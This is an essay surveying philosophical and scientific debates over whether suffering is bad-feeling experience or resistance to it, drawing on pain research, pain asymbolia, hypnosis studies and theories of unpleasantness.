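# Is suffering unpleasant experience itself, or resistance to it?

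## The two claims and four cases to test them on

Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, but it is much less clear what suffering is. The popular saying "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional" implies that it is distinct from pain. People often credit the line to the Buddha or to the novelist Haruki Murakami, but Murakami heard it from another runner. The earliest printed use collected in Barry Popik's *Pain is inevitable, suffering is optional* is from a 1980 recovery book for members of Alcoholics Anonymous, in which a speaker says he heard it from a sponsor. The saying does resemble the Buddhist parable of the second arrow, in which a person's reaction to a wound injures them further.

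People now give the saying as advice. Ed Batista argues in *Pain Is Mandatory. Suffering Is Optional* that pain comes with having a body and a social life, while suffering is "a consequence of how we view our pain" and so, to some degree, a choice. Ingraham, in *Suffering with pain is "optional"?*, finds wisdom in the saying but also "great potential for abuse" when the pain is physical and chronic. Whether the advice is sound depends partly on what "suffering" means, and there are two main answers.

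On the valence view, a person suffers if and only if her experience feels bad, whatever her attitude to it. Some versions add that it must feel bad enough, or for long enough. On the attitude view, a person suffers only if she also has some attitude against what she is experiencing, such as minding or resisting it.

Jamie Mayerfeld holds a valence view. Brady (2025), in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, quotes Mayerfeld's definition of suffering as "a state of feeling bad overall", along with the psychiatrist Brent Kious's gloss that a disagreeable feeling is suffering once it is worse than being unconscious. Michael Brady, a philosopher at Glasgow, defends the attitude view. In *Suffering as Experiential* (2022), he says that a person suffers when and only when she has an unpleasant experience and an occurrent desire that it not be occurring. An occurrent desire is one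 that is currently directing her attention or motivating her to act, unlike a standing preference that is inactive. Brady calls having such a desire about an unpleasant experience "minding" it.

Both views concern suffering that someone experiences, and whether all suffering must be experienced is a separate dispute. We also say that a football team suffers a defeat or a coastline suffers erosion, and a few philosophers build theories on a wider use of the word. Jennifer Corns, for example, holds that a person suffers when something significantly disrupts her agency, whether or not she feels anything.

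### A hand in ice water

Pain researchers often use cold water to produce pain in volunteers. *Pain sensitivity in posttraumatic stress disorder and other anxiety disorders* (2014) describes a version of the test in which participants put a hand and forearm into water at 1–2 °C. They report when the cold becomes painful, and they may take the arm out when they can no longer stand it. They also rate how intense and how unpleasant the pain is, on separate scales.

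Three things may be present in such a participant. The first is the pain sensation, a bodily feeling with a place, a strength and a character, considered apart from how bad it feels. The thirteen people in *Short‐latency afferent inhibition is reduced with cold‐water immersion of a limb* (2024) most often picked the words "sharp" and "burning" for it (92 per cent each), then "aching" and "throbbing" (77 per cent each). The second is its unpleasantness, or how bad it feels. The participant may also react against the whole experience, which people who like the saying call resistance. Bustan, Gonzalez-Roldan and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering*, interviewed 24 volunteers after applying painful pressure to their hands. Some of the phrases they distilled from the interviews sound very like this reaction: "I cannot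 take the pain anymore", "I do not want to experience what is happening to me".

Pulling the hand out is a poor sign of resistance. In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the philosopher David Bain imagines someone who drops a wedding ring into a freezing pool and plunges her hand deeper despite the pain. The pain is still unpleasant and still gives her an urge to withdraw her hand, but her desire for the ring is stronger. Bain notes that many philosophers find it compelling that unpleasantness motivates people by itself, without an additional desire. If so, the urge to withdraw is already part of the unpleasantness, and resistance must be something more than that urge, though it is not obvious what.

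Laboratory research gives the three-part division some support. Price (2000) described a sequence from the intensity of the sensation, to its unpleasantness, to "secondary affect", meaning emotions about what the pain may imply for the future. Secondary affect is not quite the same as resistance, though, because someone can dread what a pain means without fighting the pain, or fight the pain without thinking about the future.

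Bustan and colleagues asked volunteers to rate intensity, unpleasantness and suffering separately, and let them decide what the words meant. In an earlier analysis of such ratings, the researchers had identified suffering as a component independent of the other two, although intensity explained most of the variation. People given three scales tend to look for three things to report, which weakens this evidence. Scientists are divided in roughly the same way as philosophers. Bustan and colleagues note that pain scientists have treated suffering sometimes as a stronger form of unpleasantness and sometimes as an added element made up of several negative emotions.

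The debate often uses the technical word "qualia" (singular: "quale"), which means the felt qualities of an experience, or what it is like to have it. Michael Tye's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* include running one's fingers over sandpaper, smelling a skunk and staring at a patch of turquoise paint. Some philosophers use the word only for something more contentious, such as qualities that are non-physical and beyond description, and a philosopher who denies that there are qualia may be denying only those. It is difficult to deny that there are qualia in the broad sense.

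Valence is the positive or negative side of an experience. *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure* (Bain and Brady, 2014) begins by contrasting a hand in freezing water with a mouthful of one's favourite wine. The wine has positive valence, while the cold water has negative valence, or unpleasantness. The burning quality of very cold water is a quale. Philosophers have not settled whether its unpleasantness is a further quale or something of another kind, such as a desire that the experience stop.

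### Two ways to read "resistance causes suffering"

Bain and Brady use the example of Fred, the shortest person in a room, to explain how a desire could make an experience unpleasant without acting on the experience. One answer to what makes Fred the shortest is that a childhood illness stunted his growth. Another is that everyone else is taller. Both answers may be true. The illness is a cause, because it came earlier and worked through a chain of events in Fred's body, and some other misfortune could have had the same result. The others' greater height did nothing to Fred, since being the shortest just is being shorter than everyone else.

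Someone who says that resistance causes suffering may be making either of two claims. The causal claim is that resistance produces suffering, as the illness produced Fred's short stature. For example, a participant who braces against the cold and tells herself she can't bear it ends up feeling worse. The constitutive claim is that resistance is part of what suffering is, so a person who does not resist is not suffering, however bad she feels.

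Pain scientists commonly make the causal claim. *Pain and the Triple Network Model* (2022) describes how the sensation of pain can lead to suffering through unpleasantness and "catastrophizing", which means magnifying the threat, feeling helpless and being unable to stop thinking about the pain. In people who cope poorly, catastrophizing could make the pain both more unpleasant and more intense. A defender of the valence view can accept all of this, because she thinks that resisting makes an experience feel worse and that feeling worse is suffering more. But she denies that the suffering would end if the resistance went away and the experience still felt just as bad.

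The modest causal claim, that resistance is one cause of suffering among several, is too weak to support the saying, because a person who stops resisting may suffer less and still suffer. For suffering to be optional in the saying's sense, resistance must be either a cause without which suffering never occurs or a part of suffering itself. People must also be able to stop resisting, which is a separate question. The causal and constitutive claims also need different evidence. A study in which people stop resisting and report that the pain feels less bad supports the causal claim but is not evidence for or against the constitutive claim. Testing the constitutive claim would require a case in which people stop resisting but the unpleasantness remains.

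English grammar makes it easy to slide from one claim to the other. Kauppinen (2019) points out in *The World According to Suffering* that a person can suffer from a loss and also from grief. The loss is a source of the suffering, while the grief is a way of suffering and may be what the suffering consists in. On Kauppinen's own theory, to suffer is to experience one's whole situation as bad, feel averse to it, and sense that one cannot change it for now. Toothache causes that condition, whereas grief is a form of it.

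### Four cases

Arguments between the two views keep returning to a few kinds of person, in whom sensation, unpleasantness and resistance occur together or come apart.

| Case | Pain sensation | Unpleasantness | Resistance or longing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary sufferer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The indifferent patient | Yes | No | No |
| The craver | No | Open to dispute | Yes |
| The accepting meditator | Yes | Yes | No |

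The first example is an ordinary sufferer, Kauppinen, who had an infected wisdom tooth. Painkillers stopped working. Kauppinen could not sit, stand or lie on the floor, found the children's everyday requests infuriating, could think of only one thing, and in a panic went looking for a dentist on call. This counts as suffering on both views. Both also have to explain Kauppinen's milder example of stepping on a Lego block, which certainly hurts but which few people would call suffering. Defenders of the valence view can say that the pain is too slight or too short. Defenders of the attitude view can say that the person has no time, or no reason, to resist it.

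The indifferent patient has pain asymbolia, a very rare condition that follows strokes and brain tumours. Two Viennese psychiatrists, Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder, discovered it in 1928. As Bain recounts in The Philosophers' Magazine, they and their successors pinched such patients, pricked them with pins and gave them electric shocks. The patients reported pain but said it was "nothing", and they did not wince or pull away. Lobotomy patients sometimes said something similar about their chronic pain, but they react normally to pin-pricks, and Bain suspects that they still find the pain unpleasant but no longer worry about it. According to a review of Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Grahek concludes that asymbolia is the only clear-cut case of someone feeling pain without finding it at all unpleasant.

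The craver has no bodily pain. *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* (Kious 2025) mentions a person who suffers because she craves heroin and wants not to crave it. Loneliness can be similar. Kauppinen observes that someone can wish violently to be close to another person without any hurt they could point to. If "pain" means bodily pain, a formula popular among meditators, "suffering = pain × resistance", gives zero in these cases. Defenders of the valence view have to decide whether craving itself feels bad. If it does, the craver suffers for the same reason as anyone else. The attitude view has difficulty because minding, in Brady's sense, is a desire to be rid of an unpleasant experience, whereas the lonely person wants company.

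The accepting meditator feels the burning of the cold water, finds it unpleasant and lets it be. The two views disagree most sharply about this case. The valence view implies that she suffers if the experience feels bad enough, while the attitude view implies that she does not. Kious describes a similar case, in which two invented patients, Sigmund and Aaron, reach an emergency room at the same moment with identical heart attacks. Sigmund is terrified. Aaron has practised mindfulness meditation for years and is in pain but unafraid. Kious judges that Sigmund is suffering more. Aaron's case does not quite match the accepting meditator's, because a person can be unafraid and still want the pain gone.

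Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could fit the description. On a theory that goes back to David Armstrong in the 1960s, calling an experience unpleasant just means that the person having it wants it to stop for its own sake. (Wanting a pleasant back rub to stop so that you can get on with work does not count.) If Armstrong is right, the unpleasantness disappears along with the desire, and a meditator who had no wish for the pain to end would be in the same state as an indifferent patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* sets out the usual objection, that people want a pain to stop because it is painful, not the other way round. If so, the unpleasantness comes first and might outlast the desire.

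Brady distinguishes two desires, so that a desire theory of unpleasantness can still allow for the accepting meditator. In Brady's account, a desire that the sensation not be occurring helps to make the experience unpleasant, and a further desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring turns it into suffering. A meditator might then still want the burning to stop but no longer mind the unpleasant experience of it. *Our concept of suffering probably includes both unpleasantness and desire/wanting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses some sympathy for this definition but questions whether it makes sense, since it is hard to see how the second desire would work differently from the aversion already there. Introspection may not help the meditator tell whether the first desire remains, because Brady holds that the desires that make a sensation unpleasant are not present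 to consciousness, and that philosophers posit them to explain why unpleasant experiences move people and give them reasons to act.

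## Pain as a sensation and pain as an unpleasant experience

The word "pain" is almost as ambiguous as "suffering". English speakers use it both for a bodily sensation, such as a burning or an ache, and for an experience that must feel bad to count as pain, usually without noticing the difference. Suppose a patient who has just had morphine tells a nurse that the pain is still there but no longer bothers her. If "pain" means a sensation, she may simply mean that the sensation remains but no longer feels bad. If feeling bad is part of what "pain" means, her report is odder, because either she is using the word loosely for something that resembles pain, or the experience still feels bad and she somehow doesn't care. Some philosophers base their accounts on the first meaning. Olivier Massin, for example, holds that pains are bodily and that suffering is an attitude towards them.

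The saying "pain is inevitable, suffering is optional" has two possible meanings. It could mean that the burning sensation will come anyway but need not feel bad. A defender of the valence view can accept this, because she thinks that a burning sensation that does not feel bad is not suffering. Or it could mean that the sensation will come and will feel bad, but that even so nobody has to suffer. Only this stronger claim contradicts the valence view, and it is easy to mistake evidence for the weaker claim as support for the stronger one.

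### The official definition

Most pain researchers and clinicians use the definition published by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). Since 2020, IASP has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies "actual or potential tissue damage", or that resembles such an experience. Unpleasantness is therefore part of the meaning. The notes to the original 1979 definition were more explicit, describing pain as "always unpleasant and therefore also an emotional experience" and stating that a pricking that is not unpleasant should not count as pain.

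The association's definition calls pain "unpleasant", but a draft of the revision used "aversive" instead. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) report in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the task force made the change because "aversive" might apply better to some animals. When the task force invited comments, 808 people in 46 countries replied, with 41.7 per cent satisfied and 41.5 per cent dissatisfied. Critics said that laypeople would not understand "aversive" and that it was hard to translate. Someone also pointed out that athletes do not always avoid pain, even though it is unpleasant. Raja and colleagues explain that "unpleasant" refers to the negative feeling, while "aversive" refers to a negative feeling that changes what a person is motivated to do.

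Three philosophers whom the task force consulted (Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea) had proposed a definition that came closer to including an attitude. They defined pain as an experience like the one that tissue damage typically causes, and "easily regarded by the experiencing subject as undesirable". The final definition has no such clause. Under the association's definition, a person can be in pain without taking any view of her pain or doing anything about it. The task force did not try to answer whether she is then suffering.

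Amanda Williams and Kenneth Craig wanted to replace "unpleasant" with "distressing" in the IASP definition of pain, because most of the pain that doctors treat is much worse than unpleasant. The philosopher Murat Aydede disagrees. In *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?* (2019), he argues that "unpleasant" is an umbrella term for negative valence of any strength, and that English has no better one. Most pains are slight, and a definition of pain has to cover those too.

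Williams and Craig also wanted the definition to mention social and cognitive components. Aydede distinguishes what influences pain from what pain consists of. There is good evidence that thoughts and social circumstances influence pain, but that doesn't make them components of it, just as evidence that the weather influences pain doesn't make weather a component.

The definition is hard to apply to the indifferent patients, who report pain but do not seem to find it unpleasant. Under the 1979 note, what they feel is not pain. Under the 2020 notes, which leave out the remark about pricking, clinicians should respect a person's report of pain, including the reports of these patients. But the definition itself still requires unpleasantness.

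In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* (2026), Cohen, Weisman and Quintner criticise a different part of the definition. (Milton Cohen also helped write the 2020 revision.) They object that the definition links pain to tissue damage and then removes the link with the word "resembling". If a patient says it feels as if there were a knife in her back and her doctor finds no damage, neither of them is wrong by the definition. They propose linking pain instead to nociception, the nervous system's signalling of harm, which they want to understand more broadly than usual. The clinician would judge whether it is present. On their view, a patient without nociception would be in distress, which her doctor should respect, but she would not be in pain. They concede that patients may be offended by this.

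They also want to distinguish pain clearly from suffering, and they think doctors who did so would better appreciate their patients' suffering. They adopt an earlier definition of pain-related suffering as a severely negative response to a perceived threat to one's "integrity as a self and identity as a person". This definition makes suffering more than unpleasantness by adding a perceived threat. Someone could perceive a threat without resisting anything, so the definition matches neither of the two views under discussion.

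Tying pain to nociception does less to separate pain from suffering than Cohen and colleagues suggest. It does separate pain from grief, but when a volunteer holds her hand in ice water, the burning, its unpleasantness, her dread and her struggle against it all depend on nociception, so the criterion gives no way to divide the pain from the suffering. Two of the definitions they offer keep the word "unpleasant". The last one drops it and makes pain "a mutually recognised experience contingent on nociception", which might allow what the indifferent patients feel to count as pain again, although their argument is not about such patients. The history of the word "pain" doesn't support them either, since according to Raja and colleagues it comes from the Anglo-French *peine*, which meant both pain and suffering.

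### Rating intensity and unpleasantness separately

*Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* observes that people in pain generally do not distinguish its sensory and emotional components. Researchers who want separate ratings therefore have to teach volunteers the difference. A common instruction compares pain to a radio, which can be rated both for how loud it is and for how unpleasant it is to listen to. Other researchers use words instead of numbers. In the 1970s Richard Gracely and colleagues drew up one list of words for the intensity of pain ("weak", "intense") and another for its unpleasantness ("distressing", "unbearable").

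Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024) note in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* that the sensory and affective sides of pain are closely linked under most circumstances, so volunteers who rate them on separate scales might be rating one thing twice. One way to check is to change one side and see whether the other stays the same.

Pierre Rainville and colleagues in Montreal did this with hypnosis, in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997). Eight volunteers put a hand into pleasantly warm (35 °C) or painfully hot (about 47 °C) water for a minute at a time while a PET scanner measured blood flow in their brains. According to *Cerebral mechanisms of hypnotic induction and suggestion* (1999), which analysed the experiment further, the volunteers were first at rest, then under hypnosis without suggestions about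 pain, and then under hypnosis with suggestions that changed how unpleasant the pain was.

Rainville described the suggestions to a colleague in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*. To make the pain less unpleasant, people were told that they would still feel the burning and pricking, but that "a sensation of comfort and well-being will just sweep through your hand" and on through the body. The suggestion for more unpleasantness was the reverse.

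The volunteers' ratings changed for unpleasantness but not for intensity. The hot water produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, after the suggestion of greater unpleasantness than after the suggestion of less. Activity there also correlated with the unpleasantness ratings. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, did not differ significantly.

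Hofbauer and colleagues, in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001), tried the converse, suggesting to ten volunteers that the sensation itself would be stronger or weaker. This time activity in the somatosensory cortex changed. They call the pair of results a double dissociation, but the ratings separated in only one direction. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation and Pain Affect* (1998) reports that when suggestions altered intensity, the ratings of unpleasantness changed too. One would expect this if Price is right that unpleasantness normally follows from the intensity of the sensation, because changing the intensity would then also change the unpleasantness, while the unpleasantness could still be changed without affecting the sensation.

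Rainville picked the eight participants from earlier groups of 20 to 24 because their unpleasantness ratings had shifted most and their intensity ratings least. Their steady intensity ratings in the scanner are therefore unsurprising, and the result shows only that some people can separate unpleasantness from intensity. The earlier groups give broader evidence because their members ranged from barely to highly hypnotisable. Rainville, Carrier and colleagues (1999), in *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation*, found that unpleasantness changed largely independently of intensity in those groups too.

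In one of the experiments, the volunteers' hearts sped up more when they rated the pain as more unpleasant, but not when they rated it as more intense. This suggests they weren't just giving the ratings they thought the hypnotist wanted, since heart rate is harder to fake than a rating. The brain scans are weaker evidence than they look. Miltner and colleagues point out that most of the structures active in pain also respond to anything new, so activity in the cingulate cortex is not a reliable measure of unpleasantness.

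These experiments make it likely that the intensity of pain and its unpleasantness are distinct. They don't bear on the dispute about suffering, because the volunteers did not rate how much they suffered or minded the pain. Making a pain less unpleasant also doesn't show that a pain can have no unpleasantness at all. Philosophers look to patients for examples of such pain.

### Pain asymbolia

Patients with pain asymbolia don't react to pain in the usual way. Some smile or laugh while a doctor is hurting them, and offer their hands for more. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex that takes in signals about the state of the body. These patients also failed to react to threatening gestures and spoken threats, which has become important because threats don't cause physical pain.

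Nikola Grahek gives the simplest explanation. Ordinary pain has a sensory part and a part that makes it unpleasant and moves us to act. Brain damage has removed the second part, leaving pain that does not feel bad. Grahek thinks this shows how little the sensation amounts to by itself.

Colin Klein argues in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) that Grahek misdescribed the patients. They don't flinch when somebody threatens them, which a change in their pain alone would not explain. Klein proposes that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Their pain may be much like anyone else's, including its demand to protect the body, but they are not moved by that demand because their bodies no longer matter to them.

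In *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014), David Bain agrees with Klein that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, and that this explains why threats do not trouble them. But he argues that the loss of care also changes the pain. On his theory, a pain's unpleasantness consists in its presenting something happening in one's body as bad for one, and a person who does not care what happens to her body cannot experience it that way. Bain therefore agrees with Grahek that the patients' pain is not unpleasant, and explains this by the loss of care that Klein describes.

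Philip Gerrans compares asymbolia to depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own thoughts and feelings, as though they were happening to someone else. He suggests that the insula helps give people the sense that their bodily signals concern them. When that sense is lost, the patient registers the pain but does not feel that it matters to her.

Remarks like "it's nothing" fit all four accounts, so it would help to know whether such a patient would mind being seasick, which is unpleasant but poses little threat to the body, and whether her pain seems to her to be her own. Bain's account currently seems the best because it explains the patients' indifference to threats without implying that someone who laughs at a pinprick finds it as unpleasant as other people do. But it depends on a contested theory of unpleasantness, and the patients are few and have brain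 damage.

Not everyone accepts that there are pains without unpleasantness. Sapien Cordoba (2018), in *The Unpleasantness of Pain*, calls asymbolia the strongest candidate and holds that a theory of pain should allow for the possibility, but denies that the evidence is good enough. Someone who learned the word "pain" before her stroke may keep using it for sensations that have changed more than she realises.

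The reverse, unpleasantness with hardly any sensation, also seems to occur. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the somatosensory cortex. When they applied a hot laser to the affected hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He could not say what it was like, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "pain". But he said he wanted to avoid it, so the wish to be rid of the feeling had survived along with its unpleasantness.

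### Morphine, brain surgery and chili

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), Daniel Dennett drew philosophers' attention to reports that people who take morphine after a pain has begun often say the pain continues but they no longer mind it. These may not be cases of what the attitude view requires, an unpleasant experience that the person doesn't mind in Michael Brady's sense. Patients don't use "mind" as Brady does, and a person would also naturally say "I don't mind it any more" if the pain had stopped being unpleasant, which would leave no unpleasant experience to mind.

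Controlled studies do not all support the morphine reports either. In 1979, Gracely and colleagues gave volunteers fentanyl, an opioid like morphine, and stimulated the nerves in their teeth. The drug reduced the intensity of the pain but not its unpleasantness, roughly the opposite of what the reports would suggest. Brief shocks to a tooth in a laboratory are quite unlike a wound or cancer, so the reports may still be true of the patients who gave them, but they are not a safe basis for a theory.

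Surgeons have reported similar cases. Matthew Whalley, in *Hypnosis and pain research*, notes that in 1962 Foltz and White made patients' pain less unpleasant by making lesions in the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that later stood out in Rainville's scans. Lobotomy cuts connections further forward in the brain, and its effects are harder to interpret. If Bain is right that lobotomy patients still find their pain unpleasant and just no longer worry about it, they come closer than asymbolic patients to having unpleasantness without suffering. But someone who no longer worries about a pain can still want it to stop.

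Chili is an example many readers can check. In *The Agony of Reason*, the philosophers Fulkerson and Cohen explain that capsaicin, the compound that makes chili hot, acts on receptors that normally respond only to high temperatures, so the mouth signals heat when there is none. They say that learning this does nothing to lessen the suffering. That may be true for people who dislike spicy food, but many people choose to eat it. The psychologist Paul Rozin, who calls this "benign masochism", found that many of them like the burn best when it is just below the level they find unbearable.

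Chili eating can be understood in more than one way. In discussing masochism, Sapien Cordoba observes that people sometimes go through with a pain despite its unpleasantness and sometimes because of it. Chili eaters might be doing either, perhaps putting up with the burn for the flavour or enjoying the thrill of standing it. In both cases the burn still feels bad. Alternatively, it may have stopped feeling bad to them, leaving only the sensation. Many chili eaters would say that they like the burn itself, which favours this last reading. But they can't directly compare today's burn with the one they hated as children, so they can't be sure that the sensation has stayed the same while their liking for it changed. If the burn is not unpleasant to them, they are not in pain by the IASP definition, even if it makes their eyes water.

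Asymbolia and the burn of chili each appear to show that a pain sensation can occur without being unpleasant. This doesn't favor the attitude view over the valence view, because both imply that an asymbolic patient is not suffering. To support the attitude view, we would need a person whose experience still feels bad but who does not suffer. Bain takes Klein to think that asymbolic patients' pain is still unpleasant. If it is, these patients would be examples, but we would have to believe that they feel bad while they laugh. Reports from morphine and lobotomy patients don't establish whether their pain remained unpleasant. To find out, someone would have to ask such a patient to rate the unpleasantness as well as the intensity. The attitude view would be supported if she rated the unpleasantness as high as before but said she did not mind.

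## Valence and what makes an experience unpleasant

Suppose a doctor asks a patient on morphine how unpleasant her pain is, and she rates it as high as before but says she no longer minds. Whether anyone should believe her depends on what unpleasantness is. If a pain is unpleasant because of how it feels, she could be right. But if Armstrong was right that calling it unpleasant just means she wants it to stop, her report is nearly contradictory, and so is the description of the accepting meditator.

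The question covers more than pain. A mild itch is unpleasant, but nobody would call it painful, and severe queasiness is very unpleasant but not quite a pain. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) imagines a torturer called Tina who is careful never to cause pain. She dresses her victims in itchy wool and won't let them scratch, feeds them rotten food until they are sick, and holds their heads under water. Anyone who thinks it wrong to inflict needless pain would condemn Tina too. Heathwood concludes that moral philosophers who write about pain really have unpleasantness in mind.

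A theory of unpleasantness should explain what itching, nausea and grief have in common, why unpleasantness is bad for the person who feels it, and why it moves her to act. Each of the main theories explains only some of these well.

### Unpleasantness as a felt quality

The simplest theory is that unpleasantness is part of how an experience feels. C. D. Broad called this quality "hedonic tone" and thought that nobody can define it but everyone knows it from experience. Stuart Rachels defends a more cautious version in *Is unpleasantness intrinsic to unpleasant experiences?* (2000) and at greater length in his dissertation, *Hedonic value* (1998). He argues that an experience is unpleasant because of its own features, not because of anything the person thinks or does about it. On this view, an exact duplicate of your headache would be just as unpleasant for anyone else who had it.

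Rachels gives two reasons to think that unpleasantness is part of the experience itself. First, when you twist your ankle or jam your finger, the unpleasantness seems to be right there in the experience. He admits that introspection can go wrong but thinks it still counts as evidence. Second, he asks how the rival theories could explain why unpleasantness is bad. On those theories, a sensation is neutral until the person dislikes it or has an urge to end it, and it is puzzling that adding a dislike to something neutral should produce something awful. One might answer that likes and dislikes make all sorts of things matter, as when someone likes a worthless baseball card. Rachels thinks the card is good for its owner only because it gives him pleasant experiences.

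The usual objection, which philosophers call the heterogeneity problem, is that unpleasant experiences feel too different from one another. A toothache throbs in one place, while nervousness may have no location. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard asks what nausea, migraine, menstrual cramps, pinpricks and pinches could have in common if their painfulness lay in the character of the sensations. Heathwood adds that pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, whereas two felt qualities, such as the sounds of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, usually aren't.

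Rachels agrees that unpleasant experiences have no common feel. He suggests that they all count as unpleasant because each is bad on account of how it feels. This has the odd result that the existence of unpleasant experiences by itself proves that some things are bad, so a sceptic about value would have to say that nobody has ever had one. The suggestion also makes it uninformative to say that nausea is bad because it is unpleasant.

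Some defenders of the felt-quality theory have a better reply to the heterogeneity problem. They think unpleasantness is like colour, a general property that always comes in some specific form. Red and blue have no shade in common, but both are colours, and a red wall doesn't look coloured in addition to looking red. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. A drum and a whistle sound nothing alike, yet one can be louder than the other. Similarly, a toothache could be more unpleasant than a nervous moment without their sharing any other quality. A dimension with two sides would also explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. The heterogeneity problem is therefore evidence against a separate ingredient found in every unpleasant experience, but it doesn't show that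 unpleasantness is not felt.

Some people who examine their own pain report finding no badness in it. In *Suffering?* (2012), the pseudonymous blogger muflax describes waiting for a headache or other pain and then examining it on a meditation cushion. The pain had a texture and perhaps a location and a size, and it flickered. Sometimes the thought "this is bad" came up, and sometimes a flinch pushed attention away. But neither the thought nor the flinch seemed bad in itself, and muflax found no badness beyond these parts. Muflax reports the same result for sorrow, grief and disgust.

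This is one person's report, and muflax credits it to several kinds of meditation, drugs and much else. Close attention may have stopped the pain from being unpleasant, leaving no unpleasantness to find. If unpleasantness is related to particular feels as colour is to red, it was also a mistake to look for it as something separate from the texture. Someone who thinks that unpleasantness involves a desire could say that it may consist of the texture and the flinch together, so inspecting each by itself was bound to miss it.

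### Unpleasantness as a description or a command

David Bain explains asymbolia with a theory he calls evaluativism. He thinks a pain is a perception, correct or mistaken, of damage to one's body, and that it is unpleasant when it also represents the damage as bad for the person.

Bain's main argument, in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), starts from the observation that someone who lifts her foot out of a scalding bath usually has a reason that the rest of us can understand. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a person disposed to switch on any radio that is off. Knowing about the disposition, we could predict what this person will do, but we still wouldn't see the point of it. We would begin to understand if it struck the person as good for radios to be on. Bain thinks a bare urge to end a pain is like this disposition and doesn't make sense of moving the foot, whereas an experience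 in which something bad seems to be happening to the foot does.

Evaluativism also fits cases where the meaning of an injury affects how much it hurts. Henry Beecher reported that soldiers in hospital after the Anzio landings of 1944 felt less pain than civilians with similar injuries, and he suspected this was because their wounds had saved them from the battlefield. On Bain's theory, the soldiers' relief could have made their bodies feel less badly off. Other pain researchers doubt Beecher's explanation, because people often feel no pain for a good while after an injury even when they regard it as a disaster.

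Bain's theory covers only pain, and boredom and loneliness don't seem to represent damage to the body. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, extends the idea to all valence. He argues that negative valence represents something as bad and positive valence as good, where good and bad are roughly what helps or harms a living thing. These representations don't require concepts, so simple animals can have them. Carruthers argues mainly from the role of valence in learning and choice. The brain raises the value it assigns to a kind of outcome when the outcome feels better than expected, and lowers it when the outcome feels worse. He infers that valence must at least carry information about value.

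Other philosophers compare unpleasantness to a command. Barlassina and Hayward think that every unpleasant experience includes the command "less of me!", where "me" is the whole experience. Manolo Martínez thinks the command in a pain is to get rid of a bodily disturbance. Colin Klein once proposed a command to stop whatever one is doing, but Carruthers points out that Klein's later theory explains only the sensory part of pain, not its unpleasantness. A command seems well suited to explaining why pain moves people to act, because many philosophers doubt that information alone can move anyone who doesn't already want something.

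Carruthers objects that emotions contain urges to act that are separate from their valence. A hiker who meets a bear freezes or feels an urge to run, and on his reading of the science, the brain produces this reaction directly from its appraisal of the bear rather than from the bad feeling. A command to get away from the bear would therefore not be what makes the fear unpleasant. The command "Less of me!" avoids this problem because it is about the experience, not the bear. Carruthers still thinks it is incomplete, since the command would also have to carry information about value.

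Both kinds of theory have difficulty explaining why it makes sense to take painkillers. If you learn that you are seriously ill, the illness is bad for you, and so is the worry that follows, but your true belief that you are ill is not a further misfortune. Similarly, if an unpleasant toothache only informs you that your tooth is in a bad state, it is hard to see what is bad about the ache itself. Taking a painkiller would be like shooting the messenger. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, attributes this objection to Murat Aydede, Michael Brady, Matthew Fulkerson and Hilla Jacobson, and tries to answer it.

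Treating pains as commands explains their unpleasantness no better. If a pain is an order to take your foot out of the bath, a painkiller removes the order without your obeying it, and Bain asks what is so bad about being under an order. Comparing the order to a shout so loud that it hurts your ears is circular, because the hurting is what needed explaining. The fact that such orders usually protect the body doesn't explain the unpleasantness either. In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?*, Bain imagines an evil genius who rewires your brain so that your lover's gentlest touch is agony while real injuries cause no pain. You would have an excellent reason to stop the caresses, although they do you no damage.

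A defender of the command theory could deny that unpleasant pain is bad in itself. Martínez thinks it is bad because it intrudes on people's plans by giving priority to a new goal. Bain answers with a story about Stan, who has had a long and happy life and calmly expects a painless death within minutes. Stan is walking barefoot on a beach, waiting to see the sun slip below the horizon. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone. The pain is intense but brief, does no damage and doesn't upset him, but it draws his attention to his foot and he misses the moment. In the other version, he misses it because a rustle in the bushes distracts him. The interruption is the same in both, yet the version with the stone is slightly worse for Stan, which is difficult to explain except by the unpleasantness of the pain.

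Bain accepts that unpleasant pain is bad in itself, and he offers evaluativists two ways to explain why. One relies on pain being a perception, unlike a belief or a piece of news. The other appeals to people's desire not to have unpleasant experiences, which is very close to what Brady calls minding. If that desire is what makes unpleasant pain bad, then an unpleasant pain that nobody minded would not be bad, at least not for that reason.

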